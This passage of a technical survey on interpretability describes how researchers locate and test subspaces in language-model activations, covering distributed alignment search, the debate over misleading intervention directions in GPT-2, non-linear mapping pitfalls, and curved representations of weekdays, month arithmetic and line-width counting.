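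Multi-task DAS is the best method, but its gain in isolation came partly from a loss in cause. It changed the target attribute in only 57.1% of swaps, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DAS. On new wordings of the questions, it changed the language in 20.0% of swaps.

The subspaces can also be large. The researchers tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, and for most attributes DAS did best with 512 or 2,048, an eighth or half of the space. Learned subspaces did better than neurons and autoencoder features, but the researchers did not try a single direction, so the results don't show how well the best one would do.

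### Attributes that stayed together

When ordinary DAS swapped the continent, the timezone also changed in 62% of cases. This is unsurprising, because many timezone names, such as "Asia/Shanghai", begin with the continent. Multi-task training removed most of this side effect. But country and language remained hard to separate with all five supervised methods, as did latitude and longitude.

The average isolation score can hide such a pair. Multi-task DAS scored 82.7% on isolating the country. That average would result if each of the other five attributes changed in about 17% of swaps, but also if one changed in 86% and the other four never changed.

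The two pairs may have different explanations. A city's country largely determines its language, so the network may compute one from the other. If it does, changing the country should change the language, and the simple model is wrong to treat the two as independent. Latitude and longitude are less closely related, but both are numbers from similar ranges, so the network may store them in similar ways. Huang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

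Verbs are a more extreme example. Ordinary DAS changed a verb's past tense in 92.0% of swaps, but its isolation was only 11.9%. Multi-task training raised isolation to 88.4%, but swaps then changed the past tense only 1.2% of the time. The model probably doesn't store "walked" separately from "walks", since it can produce both once it knows that the verb is "walk". If so, any part of the activation that changes one form would also change the other.

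How well the facts are separated also depends on the layer. Multi-task DAS found a subspace for a city's country with a fairly high cause score from layer 8 onwards, but the isolation score rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, halfway through the model. The facts seem to be present in the activation before they are well separated.

### Results since 2024

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers the country, continent and language of cities in two newer models. It uses a single accuracy score, and half of its test questions are about the attribute that the swap should change. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) added random subspaces for comparison and a new method, the "semantic program", which needs no labelled answers. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, in percent.

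| Method | Gemma-2-2B: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Semantic program | 80 | 60 | 64 | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |

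The results look more modest when compared with random subspaces, which score at least 50% because half of the questions require no change. Random subspaces do better on continents, probably because many pairs of cities share one. DAS beats them by 13 to 23 points, while autoencoder features beat them by at most 10 and overall do no better than neurons.

Other variables are easier to isolate. In multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, DAS was used to find the position of the correct option, separately from the letter that labels it. Its accuracy was between 91% and 100% at the best layer of each of three language models. So a weakness of DAS can't fully explain the low scores for cities. They also depend on how language models store these facts or on the simple model used to describe them.

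*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the causal-variables part of a public competition on the benchmark. The team's two methods made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Muratore and Mathis used only linear subspaces because they consider success with a non-linear one weaker evidence about the network.

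### Learning a relation from examples

The questions about cities state which attribute to give. A language model can also infer the attribute from examples in the prompt, which is known as in-context learning. For instance, after a dozen pairs of countries and capitals, it will follow the next country with its capital.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, 2026) looked for a subspace that carries the inferred relation. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of one of 34 relations. At layer 30 of 32, they measured how the activations at the final token varied together with the output vectors of the correct answers. They kept the directions that accounted for 98% of this shared variation, which left 73 of 4,096 dimensions.

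The researchers then spoiled the prompts, for example by shuffling the answers in the examples, and transplanted parts of the activation from the intact prompts:

| Part transplanted | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% |
| Everything outside the subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| The subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
| The whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% |

The intact prompts scored 66.0%, so the subspace recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy. In another test, the researchers paired prompts about the same subject but different relations and transplanted the subspace from one to the other. The model switched to the second relation's answer in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one from an unrelated task. In Qwen2.5-7B, 45 of 3,584 dimensions recovered 83.7% of the lost accuracy.

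Tang and colleagues measured entanglement at each layer by estimating a subspace, projecting the activations for one subject in two different relations onto it, and taking the average cosine between the two projections. Entanglement is high in the early layers, where the activation mostly reflects the subject, and falls with depth. Over the same layers, the subspace holds a growing share of the activation's length, and transplants begin to work. Even transplanting the whole activation does almost nothing before layer 15, and it becomes effective mainly after layer 21.

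These results fit the idea of a compact subspace for the relation ("capital of"), but more simply, the subspace may have carried the answer itself ("Paris"). By layer 30, the model has nearly finished its computation, and the researchers built the subspace from the output vectors of correct answers. Both kinds of transplant also used the same subject, so they don't distinguish the two explanations. Transplanting the subspace from a prompt about France into one about Japan could do so. The model should produce "Tokyo" if the subspace carries the relation and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

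The rest of the activation is sometimes useful too. When the researchers added the effect of examples to a prompt that had none, the part outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy with one example and 58% with twelve, compared with 51% and about 66% for the subspace. In a translation task where the model had to infer the target language, a 92-dimensional subspace recovered 40.5% of the lost accuracy, compared with 72.0% for the whole activation.

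### Someone has to name the variables

For cities, training on interventions found subspaces that isolate an attribute better than any selection of neurons or autoencoder features. But researchers must first specify the attributes and the answer each swap should produce. For continents, they can look up the answers in an atlas. DAS cannot find an attribute that nobody has thought of, and it can give a fairly high score to a variable that the network doesn't use.

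Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show how this happens. They trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C", where each letter is a simple comparison. DAS found a place in the middle of the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with 78% accuracy. They then sorted the inputs into groups so that swaps worked within each group but mostly failed between groups. "A and B" was false in one group and true in the other. When it is false, the final answer is just C, so a subspace that tracks only C can be mistaken for one that holds the answer. Naming "A and B" as a separate variable and repeating the procedure eventually recovered the rest of the calculation. The pattern of failures can therefore help researchers correct their list of variables, though they still have to recognise what distinguishes the groups.

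In Muratore and Mathis's method, the researcher lists the possible answers and states a rule, such as that the base should take on the source's value, instead of supplying the correct answer for every swap. The network's own probabilities for the listed answers serve as the training target. A subspace trained this way can describe the network better than one trained on correct answers. Muratore and Mathis looked at swaps between school science questions where Gemma-2-2B had got the source question wrong. A subspace trained on the model's own probabilities transferred the model's answer in 85.9% of these swaps, compared with 72.1% for one trained on correct answers.

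The method did less well on cities, where the list combined the values of all three attributes. When the question was about the continent, the model's top-ranked entry was correct for only 43.8% of prompts, so the training target was often poor. Muratore and Mathis add that it may be hard to write a suitable list for more abstract variables.

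## Names in a sentence: when a subspace intervention misleads

The experiments on cities rely on the inference that the network uses a subspace to carry the information if swapping that subspace changes the answer as predicted. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a case where this inference seems to fail. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with twelve layers, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should end in "Mary".

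### How GPT-2 finds the right name

Researchers call this task indirect object identification. It is a popular test case because Wang and colleagues have already worked out its circuit, the set of components in GPT-2 small that together perform the task. The most important components are attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention block.

Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) add a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The signal mainly indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. In layers 9 to 11, "name mover" heads use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

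The position signal has only two values, so a single direction could carry it. Makelov and colleagues tested a candidate direction by swapping the activation along it between a sentence that begins "When Mary and John" and one that begins "When John and Mary". John is the giver in both, so the right answer is always "Mary". If the swap transfers the position signal, the name movers should attend to the wrong name and the model should answer "John".

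Without any swap, the model assigns "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". The researchers measured in log-odds how much of this preference a swap removed. A score of 100% means the two names became equally likely, and a negative score means the preference for "Mary" grew. They also counted how often the answer flipped.

They used DAS to learn one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another inside layer 8's feed-forward (MLP) block. Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes little to the task.

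| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |

Swapping the direction in the feed-forward block rarely flipped the answer, but it removed almost half of the preference. Swapping the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer.

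The contrast was sharper in a test of factual knowledge with a larger model, GPT2-XL. Swapping along learned directions could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but swapping the whole block had a negligible effect.

### How the swap creates a signal

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the repeated name comes second and −1 when it comes first, but no later layer uses it, so its direction is causally disconnected. The second is 0 for every sentence but would affect the answer if it changed, so its direction is dormant.

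Next, we swap along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), with (1, 0) as the base and (−1, 0) as the source. Their projections are 0.71 and −0.71, so the swap subtracts 1.41 times the diagonal from the base. The result is (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).

| What is swapped | New activation | Value that later layers use |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
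| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal only | (0, −1) | −1 |

Swapping along the diagonal copies the difference between the sentences from the disconnected coordinate into the dormant one. Swapping both coordinates copies the source's activation exactly, including its 0 in the second coordinate, so the output doesn't change.

A feed-forward block in GPT-2 small can contain many such pairs. It computes 3,072 numbers, which a matrix compresses into the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. The learned direction combined a component with no effect, about 0.65 long, and a component with an effect, about 0.75 long. When Makelov and colleagues swapped along the second component alone, the share of the preference removed fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

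They expect to find such directions in most feed-forward blocks between two components of a circuit. The signal passes through the residual stream, which is the block's input, so some disconnected direction inside the block will usually vary with it. The output matrix can write in every direction of the residual stream, so some other direction inside the block can reproduce the signal there. Both would be true even if the block had learned nothing about the task. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

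The same mechanism may explain why, as other researchers had found, a small change to a feed-forward block's weights can overwrite a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that many such edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that the effect vanishes without the disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

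The direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of check. Removing the part that the main name movers cannot use reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it. They also recommend checking which components write to a direction and which use it, as well as whether a swap changes the answer.

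### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to calling such a direction an illusion. Their main technical argument uses a toy network from Makelov et al.'s paper. The network turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and then outputs twice the second number plus the third, so its output is always x.

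Makelov and colleagues regard the third number as the faithful representation of x, since it carries x to the output. But a swap along the diagonal of the first two numbers changes the output just as well. Swapping from x = 5 into x = 1 this way gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third number is still 1.

Wu and colleagues point out that the faithful direction, (0, 0, 1), also fails the test for an illusion. Removing the part that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, a swap along this vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original effect.

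That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the swap then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. Their broader objection still holds. After rescaling, the misleading direction also keeps its full effect, because this network's output depends on only one direction, so the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in the example that introduced them. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions affect the block's output.

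In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They read a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and they note that the other measure can exaggerate an effect. For example, if a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it has removed half of the preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components share the position signal, so three contributions of this size would be enough to flip the answer. In the factual experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues suspect that these directions would not work for other facts.

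Much of this dispute is factual, and further experiments could settle it. The two groups already agree on the main measurements. In Wu and colleagues' replication, the best direction in the residual stream flipped 70% of answers, and the best one in the feed-forward block flipped 4%. They also found that the position signal emerges mostly from layer 8's attention block. A direction in that block's combined output flipped about 48% of answers, but no direction within a single head flipped any, so here again the explanation needs a group of components.

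The rest of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues see the direction in the feed-forward block as a discovery about how the network can behave. Makelov and colleagues admit that there is no agreed definition of a true explanation. The block could contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and normally cancel out, in which case swapping along one would reveal a real mechanism. They think this is unlikely, because similar cancellation would have to occur in many blocks, including random ones.

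The search also succeeds in a block with random weights, so its success can't show what the trained block learned. This is a strong reason to discount the direction as an explanation of how GPT-2 normally chooses a name. However the direction works, it is still useful to someone who only wants to change the answer. The two sides may not disagree much, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the original paper.

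### Activations that no input produces

In the two-dimensional example, every sentence has the activation (1, 0) or (−1, 0), but the swap produces (0, −1), which no sentence has. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that most interventions have this problem to some degree. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Swapping single coordinates is guaranteed to produce a natural activation only if the natural activations fill a box whose sides line up with the axes.

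Grant and colleagues measured the effect in language models for three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

Some of these departures are harmless because they lie entirely in directions that later layers ignore. Others activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs of the relevant kind never use. Grant and colleagues construct a circuit with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. The first two units respond to natural examples of A, while the third is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of class B should turn it into an A. For one of the two kinds of B, the circuit does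 output A, but only because the change activates the third unit.

A hidden pathway can also cause side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the same push leads to A in most contexts, but in others it leads to a third class, C, which would not normally win there. Researchers can't test every context, so an intervention that looks selective in the ones they test may still have side effects in others.

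The proposed correction adds a second goal to the search for a subspace. For each swap, the researchers average natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, then penalise the distance between the swapped activation and this average. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to the natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

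On artificial data with ten classes, Grant and colleagues replaced the usual objective with a modified penalty. The distance between the swapped and natural distributions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes outside the training set, so keeping swaps close to natural activations has a practical benefit even for someone who doesn't care how a swap achieves its effect.

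The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, but Grant and colleagues stress that even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also requires natural examples of the combination that the swap should produce, and these may not exist for concepts that are tied together in the data. A researcher who wants to change Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French would need activations for French-speaking Japanese cities.

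### Matching any network to any algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the rotation that DAS uses, and a network might store a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation is replaced by any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

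1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs have the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

These are mild assumptions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

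Roughly, the match is possible because each activation identifies its input. A flexible enough function can determine the input from the activation, compute the values of the algorithm's variables and put them in separate coordinates. After the swap, the reverse function can map the result to an activation that makes the remaining layers produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the function performs.

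Sutter and colleagues tested this on the names task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. When they replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network, swaps matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they violate the fifth assumption, so the problem is wider in practice than the theorem shows.

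The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the variable is stored linearly, but that they cannot formally justify the inference. The linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

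Philosophers have faced a similar problem. On early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches its states to those of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this standard was too lax. Geiger et al. suggest judging mappings in connection with generalization and prediction.

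The names task shows why testing on new inputs helps. The non-linear map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on another set. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 worked on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. But the new inputs have to differ in a relevant way, since non-linear maps did succeed on new sentences that used familiar names.

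Another option is to limit the mapping in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable, and discusses a stricter definition that assigns each variable its own block. Separate blocks alone are not enough, since Sutter and colleagues' functions also put the variables in separate coordinates.

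Using only linear maps doesn't prevent misleading results either, since the misleading direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block was linear and worked on new names. Together, these results support three requirements: the mapping should be simple and chosen before the experiment, it should work on inputs unlike those used to find it, and the same search should fail on random weights. Researchers who allow only linear maps will also miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly.

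### Finding subspaces without labels

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) divide the whole activation space into subspaces without labels or interventions, rather than searching for a variable that someone has already named. They then test whether the subspaces match variables in a known circuit.

Their method relies on features that exclude each other, like the three hands in rock, paper, scissors or the two sides of the coin. Suppose each feature can have any strength from 0 to 1. If we project the activations onto the hand plane, they fall on three line segments. If we project them onto a plane made of one hand coordinate and the coin axis, they spread over an area, because any hand can occur with either side of the coin. Points crowded onto a few lines have closer neighbours than points spread over an area.

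Huang and Hahn therefore learn a rotation, cut the rotated coordinates into blocks, and minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(hₙ⁽ˢ⁾, hₙ*⁽ˢ⁾),

where hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of activation n that lies in block s, hₙ*⁽ˢ⁾ is its nearest neighbour in that block, and N is the number of activations. They call this neighbour distance minimization. It also tends to make the blocks statistically independent, so the method may be useful even when features don't exclude each other perfectly.

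The rotation can't determine how large the blocks should be, so Huang and Hahn start with small blocks of equal size. They regularly estimate how much information each pair of blocks shares, merge pairs that share too much, and continue training. In a toy network with 40 features in two groups, the method recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly.

For GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn used four variables from the names circuit and one from a circuit that compares years. They swapped each subspace in turn and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. It is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has nearly all of it. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. The table compares their subspaces with groups of similar sparse-autoencoder features and with random subspaces.

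| Variable | Neighbour distance | Autoencoder groups | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| The repeated name itself, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Last two digits of the starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.39 |

The new method averages 0.69 on these scores, and the autoencoder groups average 0.68. Huang and Hahn report a larger gap, 0.71 to 0.56, because their average also includes two versions of the score that adjust for the size and variance of each subspace. The adjustments are reasonable, since a large subspace can have a large effect just because it contains more of the activation. But Huang and Hahn also chose their method's settings by its results on these tests, which probably inflates its scores.

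The scores measure how far each variable is concentrated in one subspace, but not whether that subspace also carries other variables. They are therefore evidence of completeness but not of purity. The subspaces may also be too coarse for this circuit. The smallest starting block has 32 dimensions, while a single direction can carry the position of the repeated name.

There is some evidence that individual subspaces hold different information. Huang and Hahn took one occurrence of the word "a" and searched for other texts with similar activations in each of four subspaces at layer 4. The matches shared the current word in one subspace, the previous word "under" in another, position in the text in a third, and the topic of licences and permission in the fourth. These roles were mostly consistent across inputs, although some of the smaller subspaces had no clear interpretation.

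Huang and Hahn then studied Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, for which no detailed circuit was available. Their prompts contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asking for the field of his prize. A model can copy "Literature" from the context or recall "Physics" from its training. To disrupt recall, the researchers took activations from a prompt with an invented name in place of both mentions of Planck. To disrupt copying, they used a prompt with only the first mention replaced, so that the question no longer matched the earlier statement.

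Qwen normally gave the answer from the context about 60% of the time. Swapping in one subspace, with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions, from the prompt that disrupts recall raised this to 100%. Swapping in the same subspace from the prompt that disrupts copying did not change how often Qwen gave the recalled answer. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected copying but not recall. Gemma also had subspaces that mainly affected either copying or recall, while the subspaces found by simpler methods tended to affect both.

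This is a selective intervention on a group of dimensions that nobody had to label in advance. Without a known circuit, though, Huang and Hahn can't check which components write to these subspaces or use them. Makelov and colleagues used that check to distinguish the faithful direction from the misleading one. The method also assumes that meaningful subspaces are at right angles to each other, so it has to merge variables that share dimensions or divide them imperfectly.

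## Days of the week and characters in a line: concepts laid out on curves

Researchers can study how a concept's values are arranged within the subspace that carries it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some language models place the days of the week on a circle, in calendar order. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, and neither coordinate stands for a day.

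### Features that need more than one dimension

Any two directions span a plane, so one needs a way to tell a concept that really takes up a plane from two concepts that happen to share one. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if someone can shift and rotate its axes so that the coordinates split into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- The groups are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
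- The feature is a mixture of parts that never occur together, at least one of which takes up fewer dimensions than the whole. Dog breeds would fit if each breed had its own direction.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. Knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, however the axes are rotated, so the coordinates are not independent. No straight line passes through more than two of the points, so no part of the circle takes up only one dimension. The hand plane in rock, paper, scissors is a mixture, because its activations fall on three line segments.

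Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. One is the smallest amount of information the two coordinates share under any rotation. The other is the largest fraction of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. The weekdays in GPT-2 small scored 0.95 bits and 47.5%, which made them a better candidate for irreducibility than most of the features they were compared with.

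The researchers found the circle with a sparse autoencoder. Two dictionary entries could span a plane, but both would have to be active for almost every point in it. The sparsity penalty therefore favours many entries, each close to a part of the circle, so neighbouring entries have similar directions. Engels and colleagues used this similarity to find circles. They grouped the entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the results. Three of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small produced circles, for days of the week, months and the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days of the week and months in Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

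### Adding days by turning the circle

Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Wednesday is at 102.9 and Saturday is at 257.1. To add two days, we rotate the activation by 2 × 360/7, or about 102.9, degrees. Monday moves to Wednesday, and Saturday moves to 360 degrees, which is Monday.

As in the hand game, no single steering vector does this from every starting point. On a circle of radius 1, the vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Thursday should give Saturday, but the result is at an angle of 146 degrees, about two and a half times as far from the centre as any day. The nearest day is still Thursday, at 154 degrees.

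The days, like the three hands, are structurally entangled for moving if later layers read each day along the direction of its own point. A push of length 1 towards Monday then raises the readouts for Tuesday and Sunday by 0.62 and lowers those for Thursday and Friday by 0.90.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The table shows how many prompts each model answered correctly.

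| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so having a circle does not mean that a model can calculate with it.

In the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear map from the five main directions of variation to a circle. At the token for the starting day, they then changed the circle coordinates to those of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's preference towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token. The circle is therefore enough to carry the starting day, but the models may also store the day elsewhere in the activation, because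 the averaging would have removed any other copies before they could affect the result.

In layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mostly on the point's angle.

### How Llama does the addition

These interventions show how the models store the starting day, but not how they add to it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the addition in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model adds the numbers instead of rotating around the circle. When asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

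They used distributed alignment search to follow the information at the last token. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months to add with more than 95% accuracy. Just after the block, swaps of the starting month worked much less often, and swaps of the answer began to work. But probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the two inputs.

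Transplants between prompts confirmed that layer 18 holds an ordinary sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations in the relevant subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about months into a sum, the model answered with the number they predicted, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Sums of 9 and 21 remained distinct, although both correspond to September. When the model got a month question wrong, the transplant still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the error often arose when the model converted the number to a month.

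The sum lies on circles too, but with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the number 14 is 4/10 of the way around, at the same point as 4 and 24. On the circle with period 2, all even numbers share one point. Combining several circles narrows down the number. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, in clusters that each handle one period. But to steer the answer with these circles, they had to make the radius ten times its natural size, so other parts of the activation probably influence the sum as well.

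Turning a circle by two days therefore describes the task correctly but not how Llama does it. The better explanation still uses planes rather than a direction for each month, but the researchers could not have found the right planes from the shape of the inputs alone.

### Counting the characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) followed a curved representation through a whole calculation. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens with no information about their width on the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, work out the maximum width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

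In the main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the model should start a new line.

A linear probe predicts the character count very well after layer 1, with an R² of 0.985, but that doesn't mean the model stores the count along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions.

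They give two reasons why the curve bends. The first is that the model has to tell neighbouring counts apart despite noise. On a straight line, the vector for 150 would therefore have to be far longer than the vector for 1. The network also rescales activations before each block, which mainly preserves their angles. Points on a line span at most 180 degrees, so 150 equally spaced counts would be only 1.2 degrees apart. Giving each count its own dimension would solve this but use 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct with vectors of similar length, but it makes some distant counts slightly similar.

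The second reason is that a linear operation can rotate a curve that spans several dimensions, but can only stretch or shift points on a straight line. The model uses such a rotation to compare the character count with the line width.

### Comparing the count with the width

An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's by another, then attends more strongly to the earlier token when the dot product of the results is large. Line-break tokens represent the width of the preceding line on a separate curve. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the matrices align each character count with a slightly larger line width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full.

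As a simplified example, suppose the character count and the line width both lie on a circle, with 2 degrees per character. A count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. A head that turns the count by 16 degrees produces the largest dot product when exactly eight characters remain. The same turn works for a count of 72 and a width of 80. With only one dimension, the head would in effect multiply the count by the width, and the product would not peak at any particular difference.

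One boundary head can't measure precisely how many characters remain in the line, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 remain. The model therefore uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Their summed output traces a curve in roughly two dimensions, with a different point for each relevant distance from the end of the line.

Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. If we plot the characters remaining on one axis and the word's length on the other, the example is at (8, 10). The word fits if the first number is at least as large as the second, so a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived a boundary from average activations, and it worked fairly well on real text, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is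 perfect. A single direction is therefore nearly enough for the final decision to break the line, even though the two quantities it depends on lie on curves.

Several heads also produce the character count together. Five heads in the first layer each estimate it roughly from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output is almost a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding the next layer's heads raises this to 0.97.

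### Interventions on the count

When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the count subspace in one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the activation within the subspace's six dimensions with the average for other counts, and this was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Experiments on the subspace for the number of characters left in the line gave similar results.

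The earlier argument for subspaces predicts this selective control of a group, but the ablation measured only how well the model predicted the next token and could have missed subtler side effects.

The explanation also suggested that certain strings could disrupt the model's counting. Some of the heads that look for the previous line break also attend to "@@", which can mark a new place to start counting in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the model no longer reliably predicted a line break. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly from code, badly disrupted the model's prediction. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more, as one would expect if the heads are responsible for counting.

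### Many features or one coordinate

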